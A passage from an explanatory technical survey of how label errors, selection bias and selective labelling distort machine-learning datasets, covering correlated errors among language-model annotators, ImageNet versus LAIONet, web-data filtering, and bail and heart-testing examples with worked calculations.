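The last factor contains the input-dependent error rates, which cannot be identified from the recorded labels without further assumptions. Because the task is anticausal, photographs of the same digit may form clusters, like the melanomas and moles in the earlier example, and CausalNL relies on these clusters.

The method trains several neural networks together. One estimates the digit from the photograph, and another summarises V in a few numbers. A third is trained to rebuild the photograph from the estimate and the summary, and a fourth predicts the recorded label from the photograph and the estimate. Because the summary is short, rebuilding the photograph well requires a useful estimate of the digit. To match the resulting clusters to digits, CausalNL uses examples whose labels seem reliable. Two copies of the system select these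 examples as they train.

In a demonstration on points arranged in two crescents, with 45% of the points wrongly labelled, CausalNL recovered both classes while two earlier methods failed. This data suits CausalNL well because the classes form separate shapes. The paper argues that modelling the inputs encourages identifiability, but does not prove identifiability.

The arrow from Y* to Y is also doubtful for human annotators, who usually see only the photograph. Without that arrow, the label and the target are independent given the photograph. If a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7, knowing which the annotator chose would not help determine which digit was on the house.

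Later methods changed the diagram. *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (2023) divides the hidden features into content, which depends on the target, and style, which does not. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) separates the parts of an input that cause labelling errors from those that do not. It defines the error rates as P(y | do(y*), x) and shows that they are identifiable if the method can recover the error-causing part. Recovering that part becomes the main difficulty.

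*Bridging Generative and Discriminative Noisy-Label Learning via Direction-Agnostic EM Formulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that rebuilding images restricts CausalNL to low resolutions and diverts training from classification. Its method drops V and the rebuilding step, and uses a classifier's outputs to approximate P(x | y*). The method allows either direction between target and input. It also uses a set of plausible labels for each example, where CausalNL assumes that all classes are equally likely. The paper reports better accuracy and better estimates of the transition matrix than earlier methods of this kind, with less computation.

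### Evidence on language models as annotators

Language models' errors can depend strongly on the input. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, used gpt-3.5-turbo, now an old model, to classify entries in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The model correctly classified 64.7% of the entries in the "Database" class. When they grouped similar entries into clusters, its accuracy within this class ranged from 21.6% to 81.0% across clusters. A class-dependent correction would apply the same error rate to all of these clusters.

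Errors that depend on a variable of interest can bias an estimate more than a larger number of random errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a study of whether a drug causes adverse events, with a true effect of 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels from a more accurate annotator that missed adverse events mainly among treated patients gave 0.37, making the drug look safer than it was. The diagram for the second annotator has an arrow from treatment to M.

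The strongest evidence of shared errors comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs from each of two such datasets and 1,000 items from a related reasoning task. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common one served as the correct answer. With k annotators whose errors have an average correlation φ, the effective number of independent votes is

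k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. The majority vote of simulated models with the same individual error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time.

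Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing models from different developers did not solve the problem either, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs of models came from two different developers. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this comparison is less certain because it uses labels drawn at random from each item's pool and does not track individual people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

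The Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below a simple majority vote. Kohli concludes that better ways of combining votes cannot make up for correlated errors. Kohli did not test Balasubramanian and colleagues' models, whose gains suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic for at least some tasks.

### Whether there is a single correct label

So far the target has been a fact, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Some researchers deny that there is one correct label for tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) associates this view with Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty (2015) and Barbara Plank (2022), who argue that annotators' disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in interpretation.

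Each position implies a different diagram. In all of them the comment affects the target, since editing a comment can make it toxic:

| Position | Arrows | Meaning of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One correct label | X → Y*, X → Yᵢ, Aᵢ → Yᵢ | At least one annotator is wrong |
| A separate truth for each annotator | X → Y*ᵢ, Aᵢ → Y*ᵢ, Y*ᵢ → Yᵢ | Annotators may hold different views |
| A written policy defines the label | X → Y*, I → Y*, X → Yᵢ, Aᵢ → Yᵢ, I → Yᵢ | At least one annotator has misapplied the policy |

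If each item has one correct label, the annotator's influence is a bias to remove, and the Dawid-Skene model is a reasonable tool for doing so. If each annotator has a separate truth, the same model would assign high error rates to annotators who consistently hold minority views. If the labeling policy defines the correct label, rewriting the policy changes the target, so older labels may become wrong even if the annotators applied the old policy perfectly.

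The choice also affects how to read accuracy figures. Balasubramanian and colleagues' model reached 79% accuracy on toxic comments, compared with 72% for a weighted majority vote. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators did, and for half of the comments in their sample, between 25% and 75% of annotators did. Accuracy on those comments is agreement with what may be a narrow majority.

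Chew and colleagues treat labelling as a form of measurement, like a survey or a psychological test. Their framework splits errors into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the annotator, and passing influences such as tiredness. To allow for separate truths, they write the target for annotator i and item j as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the shared interpretation and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from it.

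They applied the framework to a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues then defined an error in two ways and estimated how much the error rate varied between items and between annotators:

| Standard deviation (log-odds) | Error = differs from the consensus | Error = annotator later rejects own label |
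|---|---|---|
| Between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Between annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |

The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. But annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items (odds ratio 0.68), which may mean they held considered views. The first result is partly circular, because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves.

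Chew and colleagues conclude that separate truths describe this task better, but their diagnostic gives only mixed support. Under this diagnostic, if truths are separate, acceptance of a label should depend much more on who wrote it, and on the pairing of writer and judge, than on the item. But the variance was 0.94 between items, 0.02 between writers and 0.23 between pairings. The largest component, 1.16, was between judges, which could mean that some were stricter than others. All the estimates for annotators rest on four people. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may agree because they share a rule of thumb or the same training, rather than an interpretation.

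Under either view, an annotator who contradicts their own earlier label has made a mistake or changed their mind. Stable disagreement between annotators fits both views, because a lasting bias and a lasting difference of opinion can produce identical labels. Developers therefore have to choose the target based on what the model is for. If it should predict the share of users who would find a comment toxic, the annotators need to resemble the user population, and the diagram needs a selection indicator for annotators as well as for comments.

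## How choosing examples for a dataset biases it

Correct labels can still mislead if the examples are unrepresentative. The selection indicator S equals 1 for every case in a dataset, so every statistic calculated from the dataset is conditional on S = 1. It may therefore differ from the same statistic for the whole population, however many records the dataset contains.

To separate selection from labelling errors, assume for now that every recorded label is correct, so that Y equals Y*.

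### What survives selection

Suppose a clinic has photographs of 1,000 skin lesions, of which 100 are melanomas and 900 are harmless moles. As in the earlier example, 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the moles have an irregular border. The input X is the border and the label Y is the diagnosis. The clinic publishes only some of the photographs:

| Photographs published | Number | Melanomas among irregular lesions, P(Y given X) | Irregular lesions among melanomas, P(X given Y) | Melanomas overall, P(Y) |
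|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 31% | 80% | 10% |
| Chosen by border: every irregular lesion, a quarter of the smooth ones | 445 | 31% | 94% | 19% |
| Chosen by diagnosis: every melanoma, a ninth of the moles | 200 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Chosen by both: every irregular melanoma and smooth mole, a quarter of the rest | 850 | 64% | 94% | 10% |

If the clinic chooses examples by border (X), the only arrow into the selection variable S comes from X. Holding X fixed blocks every path between S and Y, so selection leaves P(Y | X) unchanged but changes P(X | Y) and P(Y). If it chooses by diagnosis (Y), the only arrow into S comes from Y. Holding Y fixed blocks every path between S and X, so selection leaves P(X | Y) unchanged but changes P(Y | X) and P(Y). These results hold whichever way the arrow between X and Y points.

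If border and diagnosis both affect S, then S is a collider between them, and selection generally changes all three distributions. The last row of the table could describe a teaching collection that favours typical cases. Its share of melanomas happens to match the clinic's, so a developer who checked only that figure would find nothing wrong. But the collection makes a lesion with an irregular border look about twice as likely to be melanoma as it is. It also makes diagnosis look easier, because the rule "irregular means melanoma" is right for 94% of lesions in the collection but only 80% of all lesions.

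Selection can distort P(Y | X) even without an arrow from Y to S. Suppose the input is how often a person visited a hospital, and the label is whether they died within a year. People who live nearby visit more often and are more likely to be in the dataset. Seriously ill people also visit more often and are more likely to die. The number of visits is a collider, and holding it fixed opens the path S ← distance → visits ← illness → death. Among people with the same number of visits, those who live far away tend to be sicker. A dataset of mostly nearby residents would therefore understate the risk of death for a given number of visits.

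### Recovering the population from selected data

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proved that selected data and a diagram are enough to determine P(y | x) if and only if S and Y are independent given X. When they are independent, P(y | x) equals P(y | x, S = 1).

When the selection probabilities are unknown, two different populations could have produced the same dataset. Suppose that 90% of the cases in a dataset are positive, whatever the input. Perhaps half of the population is positive, and the dataset includes 90% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative ones, or perhaps 90% of the population is positive and selection ignores the label. Both possibilities fit a diagram with an arrow from the label Y to selection S, since the arrow means only that Y may affect S. No amount of data from the same source can distinguish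 them.

Stronger assumptions can help correct for selection. The economist James Heckman's 1979 method, for example, assumes linear relationships and normally distributed noise. Other methods need the probability that each kind of case enters the dataset, but Bareinboim and colleagues note that this probability is often unavailable.

Data from outside the selected sample can also help. Suppose S and Y are independent given X and some further variables C. If the dataset records C, and an outside source shows how C varies with X in the whole population, then

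P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x)

On the photo-sharing site, C could be the flags, which the site has for all 8,000 uploads. In the training set, 40% of sharp photographs break the rules, which is too high. The formula cannot yet correct this rate, because the site sent annotators no sharp photographs without flags. Suppose it now sends 100 of these, chosen at random, and 10 break the rules. In the enlarged training set, 39% of sharp photographs still break the rules. But half of all sharp uploads have flags, so the formula gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, the true rate.

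When selection depends only on the label, outside data about the label can be enough to correct the bias. If the clinic chose its photographs by diagnosis, a developer who knows that 10% of all its lesions are melanomas can apply the correction for prevalence shift. This recovers the true risk of melanoma for a lesion with an irregular border, which is 31%. The correction fails for the teaching collection because P(X | Y) is also wrong in that dataset.

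### Rebuilding ImageNet from captions

ImageNet was the main benchmark for image recognition for years. Its creators searched Flickr and other sites for pictures of each class, such as "goldfish", and paid annotators to pick out the ones that showed it. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) examines how the dataset would have looked if nobody had chosen the images by looking at them.

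Two causal diagrams differ in what affects whether an example is selected for the dataset (S). In both, the class Y affects the image X and its caption T. In the first, only the caption affects selection (T → S). In the second, which has been proposed for ImageNet, the image also affects selection (X → S).

If selection uses only captions, fixing the caption T makes selection S independent of the image X. But a dataset builder usually wants the selected images of a class to be typical of that class, which means preserving P(X | Y). Fixing only the class Y does not guarantee this, because an image can affect its own caption, so the path X → T → S stays open. Shirali and Hardt expect the resulting bias to be small, because a caption contains far less information than an image and they did not search for visual descriptions. However, some of the class definitions they used do mention appearance,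 such as "large American feline resembling lion" for cougar.

To build a dataset that fits the first diagram, they used LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. An image qualified for a class if its caption contained a name for the class and was similar enough to the class's name and definition. The similarity requirement helps keep pictures of Puma shoes, for instance, out of the cougar class. They measured similarity with CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text as lists of numbers that can be compared. They then removed images that matched several classes and some other unsuitable ones. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

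Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's test images when every class was weighted equally. Weighting the classes by how common they are in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

Shirali and Hardt also found that pairs of images from the same class were significantly less similar in LAIONet than in ImageNet for almost two-thirds of the classes. Models performed worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet. We would expect this from the second diagram if annotators tended to reject unusual pictures.

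### Four tests of the image-to-selection arrow

The published study reports four tests of whether images really affected selection into ImageNet. One varies how strictly annotators chose. It uses ImageNetV2, a set of new test images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. At least ten annotators judged each candidate image, and its selection rate is the share who said it belonged to the class. From one pool of Flickr images, Recht and colleagues built three versions:

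| How they chose the images | Average selection rate | Change in model accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection rates | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection rate of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection rates in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues had reviewed all three versions by hand to remove wrong labels, but accuracy still differed by about 14 points between the strictest and the loosest version. That gap was roughly as large as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the neural networks they tested. Shirali and Hardt found that stricter selection also made images within a class more alike. The 0.73 version was about as varied as LAIONet, and most models lost a similar amount of accuracy on both. As the selection rate rose, ImageNetV2 became more like ImageNet.

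Shirali and Hardt also tested what happens when the missing arrow, from image to selection, is added to LAIONet. They built four new datasets from LAION, each about the size of LAIONet, by requiring the image as well as the caption to match the class. As they relaxed the caption requirement and tightened the image requirement, the images became less varied, until they were less varied than ImageNet's.

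The other two tests use the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's images. If images had been selected by text alone, each image's text should account for its class. Most texts matched their class well, but a substantial minority did not. For those, on average at least 5% of the other classes matched the text better.

Shirali and Hardt also searched LAION for the image whose caption was closest to each recovered text. If the image had played no part in selection, images with the same text should be about equally varied in both datasets. But the LAION images were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes.

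### What else could explain the difference

The ImageNetV2 comparison is the strongest evidence that annotators' choices make images more uniform, because the source and procedure stayed the same and only the strictness of selection changed. It does not show how much of the difference between ImageNet and LAIONet came from annotators. Search engines may also have used visual features to rank their results, which would be another causal path from image to selection.

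The tests based on recovered text are weaker. The text may be incomplete, and LAION often had no close match for it. When Shirali and Hardt required closer matches, the LAION images became more like ImageNet's, although a difference remained. Flickr photographs may also differ from other web images with similar captions, and that difference would be an effect of the source.

A few classes also have a broader meaning in LAIONet than in ImageNet. For example, "grille" means the front of a car in ImageNet, while LAIONet includes other kinds of grille. Shirali and Hardt report that such classes are too few to affect the overall results much. Models also failed on statues and paintings of Egyptian cats, which are rare in ImageNet. This failure fits the second diagram, because ImageNet's instructions told annotators to avoid drawings and paintings.

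CLIP is a possible weakness because the study used it both to choose captions and to measure variety. When a different text model chose the captions, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points, and measurements with three other image models confirmed that LAIONet is more varied. The claim that LAIONet's images are no harder to recognise is less secure because it rests mainly on CLIP's own accuracy, which differed by only 2 points between the datasets. CLIP may have an advantage on images whose captions it helped to choose. LAION's creators had also used CLIP to remove images that did not fit their captions, so LAIONet's diagram also has an arrow from image to selection. That filter probably made LAIONet less varied, so it is unlikely to explain the difference in variety.

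Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in ImageNetV2 itself. Recht and colleagues had matched the 0.73 version to ImageNet's selection rates, but ten or so annotators give only a noisy estimate of an image's true rate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to trying to match fair coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, those coins have the same record as the always-heads coins by luck, but still have only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip.

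In the diagram, the measured rate is a collider between the image's true rate and luck. ImageNet's images had already passed one round of selection, while the new candidates came from a pool with many unclear images. A candidate with a high measured rate was therefore more likely to owe it to luck. In a simple model of this process, n annotators judge each image, and the distribution of true rates in the new dataset is

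[n / (n + α + β)] × ImageNet's distribution + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × the candidate pool's distribution

where α and β describe the spread of true rates in the pool. With ten annotators and the illustrative values α = β = 2, 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered pool.

To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each image. The average selection rate was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the version meant to match it. After they corrected for this difference and the remaining noise, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from other features of the selection, such as the fact that ImageNet's images had satisfied annotators in two studies several years apart, while the new images had done so in only one.

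This bias changes the interpretation of ImageNetV2, because most of the fall in accuracy then appears to come from differences in how readily annotators accepted the images. It does not undermine the arrow from image to selection. Shirali and Hardt also reply that their argument depends only on what happens as the selection rate rises, not on exact rates.

### Filtering web-scale data

Developers now train large models on billions of web pages or captioned images, and programs do most of the selection. When a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, the inputs and labels come from the same document. A filter that scores whole documents therefore selects on both, so it can change P(next word | previous words). Developers may want this change, for example to keep the model from imitating spam. But the score is only a proxy for quality, and anything else that influences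 the score also affects which documents remain.

Writing style can affect whether a filter keeps a text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines filters trained to imitate a language model's ratings of how educational a text is. Rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia could raise its score enough to pass. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality filters can also respond to irrelevant features such as length. The texts they keep may not resemble the high-quality examples used to train them, even when filtering improves the model. The paper concludes that these filters work by removing bad text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites evidence that quality filters often systematically exclude particular communities and topics.

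Benchmarks can hide the harm from filtering a dataset if they have a similar selection bias. *FineVision* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which keeping only English captions improved scores on Western-centric benchmarks but weakened models' understanding of other cultures and their performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. In *FineVision*'s own tests on image and text data, filtering by quality scores generally did not improve performance, though it notes that other selection methods have produced gains.

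The value of filtering also depends on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of web text with several filtered versions, including one that kept 13% of the data. The unfiltered pool eventually outperformed every filtered version. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* similarly found that the best share of data to keep depends on the available computing power.

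Developers can also record a flaw instead of excluding the images that have it. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an image model whose developers removed duplicates and AI-generated pictures, reducing about 5 billion images to 3 billion. They then kept images with watermarks, blurry faces or compression damage and mentioned these flaws in the accompanying text. In the diagram, a watermark therefore has no arrow into S at this stage and becomes part of the model's input. Some selection remained because the builders of the source datasets had already applied their own filters, including checks for watermarks.

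## Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Many labels exist only because somebody made a decision about the case for another purpose. A judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether that person would return for trial, and a doctor must order a test before the hospital can confirm a diagnosis. Other decisions change the outcome itself. Intensive care, for example, can save a patient who would have died on an ordinary ward. In a diagram, a decision that reveals a label has an arrow to the selection indicator, S, while a decision that changes the outcome has an arrow to the target, Y*.

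### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem of labels that exist only when an earlier decision went a certain way. In their bail example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

Since the decision determines whether a label exists, one node can represent both, with S = 1 if the judge released the defendant. The judge relies on the case file, X, and on hidden information, Z, such as the defendant's demeanour. If Z is also related to whether the defendant would return, Y*, the diagram contains the path S ← Z → Y*, which holding X fixed does not block. As with any selection that depends on more than the input, a model can then be accurate for released defendants but wrong about jailed defendants with identical files.

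The missing labels also make it hard to tell whether a model decides better than people do. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes this difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the model would have turned down, the repayment record showed who was right. There was no such record when the officer had turned down an applicant whom the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

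### Recording untested patients as healthy

Medical datasets often label untested patients as negative, which hides the fact that their true labels are missing. Developers do this because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. Definitions of sepsis that depend on test orders or results also cause untested patients to be labeled negative.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when doctors also test some groups more than others. They call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". If S is 1 for tested patients and the test is perfect, the recorded label is Y = S × Y*. In their diagram, the input and the patient's group, G, affect testing, and nothing else links testing to the disease. For groups with the same risk at each x, it follows that

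P(Y = 1 | x, g) = P(S = 1 | x, g) P(Y* = 1 | x)

Suppose that in each of two groups, 20% of patients with a certain input have the disease, and that doctors test 90% of these patients in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates are 18% and 12%. The tests themselves make no errors, but the labels have false-negative rates of 10% and 40% because untested patients are recorded as not having the disease.

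Chang and colleagues call a group undertested if its members are less likely to be tested than other people at the same level of risk. They compare people at the same risk because one group may need the test more often, so unequal overall testing rates do not prove that doctors neglect a group. A sicker group can be undertested even when overall rates are equal.

In the simulations, undertesting the higher-risk group made the model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other, and the gap grew as doctors missed more cases. Undertesting the lower-risk group produced an AUROC gap of at most 0.01, because that group had fewer cases to miss. If the groups had the same inputs and risks, the model would perform equally well for both, because it could not distinguish between them.

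They also compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, covering 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive seven of nine common kinds of test, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not hold risk fixed, so it shows disparate censorship but does not necessarily show undertesting.

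### How testing can reverse a prediction

Leaving untested patients out of the training set avoids these false negatives, but Schubert and colleagues show that the hidden reasons for testing can still make a model rank untested patients in the wrong order. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina. The model's input is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart attacks produce a distinctive ECG, but unstable angina can occur with a normal one. To see the arteries, doctors thread a thin tube to the heart, a procedure called catheterisation, but they do this only for selected patients.

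The derivation splits the disease into Y_R, which the ECG (X) can reveal, and Y_U, which it cannot. A patient has the disease if either is present. Among all patients, Y_U has the same probability, π, whatever the ECG looks like. But doctors decide whom to test (S) using both the ECG and clinical signs (C), such as symptoms and blood tests, which the model does not see. The diagram therefore contains the path X → S ← C ← Y_U. Testing is a collider on this path, so the ECG and Y_U become associated among tested patients.

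Let a(x) be the chance of a test for patients with undetectable disease and input x, and b(x) the chance for patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of undetectable disease are

- among tested patients: π / (1 − π) × a(x) / b(x)
- among untested patients: π / (1 − π) × [1 − a(x)] / [1 − b(x)]

When an ECG looks alarming, doctors test almost everyone, so a(x) and b(x) are similar and the odds of disease are about the same among tested patients as in the population. When an ECG looks normal, doctors test few people without other warning signs, so b(x) is small and a(x)/b(x) is large. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have an unusually high rate of disease that the ECG doesn't show, and a model trained on tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

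#### The simulation in numbers

Schubert and colleagues simulated this with an input x that runs from 0, a reassuring ECG, to 1, an alarming one. The rules are:

- Of patients with undetectable disease, 90% have warning signs. Of the others, 10% do.
- Patients without undetectable disease have detectable disease with probability 0.05 + 0.30x.
- Doctors test 90% of patients with warning signs. They test the others with probability 0.05 + 0.85x.

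Suppose 10% of patients have undetectable disease. Of 10,000 patients with x = 0, doctors test 2,030:

| Patients with x = 0 | Total | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable disease, warning signs | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Undetectable disease, no warning signs | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| No undetectable disease, warning signs | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| No undetectable disease, no warning signs | 8,100 | 405 | 7,695 |

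The tested group contains 815 patients with undetectable disease. Of the other 1,215, 5% have detectable disease, or 60.75 on average. The risk among tested patients is therefore (815 + 60.75) / 2,030, or 43.1%. The untested group contains 185 patients with undetectable disease. Of the other 7,785, 5% have detectable disease, or 389.25 on average. The risk among untested patients is (185 + 389.25) / 7,970, or 7.2%.

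At x = 1, doctors test 90% of patients whether or not they have warning signs, so they test 9,000 of 10,000 patients. Of these, 900 have undetectable disease and 2,835 (35% of the other 8,100) have detectable disease. Their risk is 3,735 / 9,000, or 41.5%. Among the 1,000 untested patients, 100 have undetectable disease and 315 have detectable disease, so their risk is also 41.5%.

| | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
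|---|---|---|---|
| Risk among tested patients | 43.1% | 32.4% | 41.5% |
| Risk among untested patients | 7.2% | 22.5% | 41.5% |
| Risk among all patients | 14.5% | 28.0% | 41.5% |

A model that fitted the tested patients perfectly would assign the highest risk to patients with the most reassuring ECGs, even though, among untested patients, those with such ECGs have the lowest risk.

In these settings, undetectable cases make up about 36% of all cases. Schubert and colleagues found that the model's AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5, the value for random guessing, when this share reached roughly 35–40%, and was 0.38 when the share was 70%. They calculated these results from the known probabilities without fitting a model, so a shortage of data cannot explain them. The reversal required both selective testing and undetectable disease. A score for detectable disease alone stayed better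 than chance throughout.

#### The evidence from heart patients

The first test on real data used emergency department records. Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on patients who had catheterisation. The label recorded whether doctors reopened or bypassed a blocked artery within ten days. They applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits by patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had blocked arteries, so they compared the models using major adverse cardiac events, such as a heart attack or death, within 30 days.

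| Model | AUROC for artery procedures, catheterised patients | AUROC for cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 |

All three models did worse than chance among untested patients. They also did worse than chance at predicting deaths.

In the second test, Schubert and colleagues varied the label. They trained a separate model for each form of the disease, using ECGs from 13,589 patients at a hospital in Chongqing, all of whom had catheterisation. Among the untested emergency patients, the models for three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310, and the rate of cardiac events fell from 34.3% in the tenth of patients with its lowest scores to 5.7% in the tenth with its highest. A model for all forms together had an AUROC of 0.517. Risk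 was high at both its lowest and highest scores, much like the curve for tested patients in the simulation. Unstable angina accounted for about 70% of the positive labels used to train this combined model.

These results fit the mechanism but do not isolate it. In the first test, both the patients and the outcome changed. An artery procedure reflects a doctor's choice to treat a blockage, while cardiac events have many causes besides a missed blockage. The unstable angina model also ranked cardiac events worse than chance among catheterised patients, with an AUROC of 0.402, so moving to untested patients explains only part of its failure. The label may explain some of the rest. Heart attack patients count as negatives for unstable angina, which could teach a model to give clearly abnormal ECGs low scores even without selective testing.

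### Remedies and what they assume

| Remedy | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Weight the labelled cases | The records include every factor that affected both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of case had some chance of a label |
| Compare decision-makers | Cases reach them almost at random, and some are more lenient than others |
| Learn from experts' agreement | Experts who agree are right |
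| Calculate bounds | None about the unlabelled cases, but the answer is a range |

#### Weighting

Weighting makes labelled cases stand in for similar unlabelled ones. Giving each tested patient a weight of (1 − e)/e, where e is that patient's probability of being tested, makes the tested group resemble the untested group. Schubert and colleagues tried this in their simulation, with undetectable disease in 70% of cases. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUROC among untested patients at 0.378, while weights based on the ECG and the warning signs raised it to 0.638.

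The patients with x = 0 in the worked example show why. Doctors tested 20.3% of them, so a weight based on x alone is about 3.9 for every tested patient. Multiplying sick and healthy patients by the same number leaves the share with disease at 43.1%. The correct weights differ by warning signs:

- With warning signs, e is 0.90 and the weight is 1/9. The 810 tested patients with undetectable disease count as 90, and so do the 810 without it.
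- Without warning signs, e is 0.05 and the weight is 19. The five tested patients with undetectable disease count as 95, and the 405 without it count as 7,695.

These numbers match the untested column, so the weighted risk is 7.2%. The developers need the warning signs to calculate the weights, but not to make predictions with the model.

Weights based only on a flexible model's own inputs generally cannot correct P(Y | X), because all cases with the same input get the same weight.

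The correct weights can also be impractical. The five patients who count as 95 would make any estimate from a small dataset unstable. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, also point out that doctors often follow sharp rules that leave some patients almost no chance of a test. Their method labels untested patients with the model's current predictions, then retrains the model while checking that predicted risk multiplied by the estimated chance of a test agrees with the recorded labels. In simulations and a partly simulated sepsis task, this reduced differences between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. The method still assumes that no hidden factor affects both testing and disease, and it provides no information about the kinds of patients doctors never test.

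Schubert and colleagues suggest changing the target instead. In the simulation, a model trained only on detectable disease also reached an AUROC of 0.638 without weights. Its probabilities were less accurate for the disease as a whole because it ignored the undetectable cases. This approach also requires labels that separate detectable from undetectable disease.

#### Comparing decision-makers

One judge might jail a defendant whom another would release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this variation between judges to study 758,027 defendants in New York City. Cases went mostly to whichever judge was working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse saw similar defendants.

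Lakkaraju and colleagues compare an algorithm with judges using a method they call contraction. They start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. Because the outcomes of all these people are known, the method doesn't require knowing what a jailed defendant would have done. The algorithm then jails the riskiest of them until it has jailed as many people as a stricter judge would.

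Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed an additional 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear in court by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an additional 6.3%, in order of predicted risk. This comparison provides no evidence about defendants whom even lenient judges jail. To estimate the effect of releasing some of them, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that these defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could jail about 42% fewer people without any increase in failures to appear.

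Random assignment can also help train a model. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, add a node J for the decision-maker, with an arrow only to the decision. J is then an instrumental variable, meaning one that changes the decision but is related to the outcome in no other way. Under one further condition,

P(Y* = 1 | x) = Cov(SY, J | x) / Cov(S, J | x)

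where SY is 1 for a released defendant who failed to appear and 0 for everyone else. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with similar files. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 50, of whom seven fail to appear. The lenient judge's 30 extra releases brought nine extra failures, so the formula gives 9/30, or 30%, as the risk for all defendants with such files.

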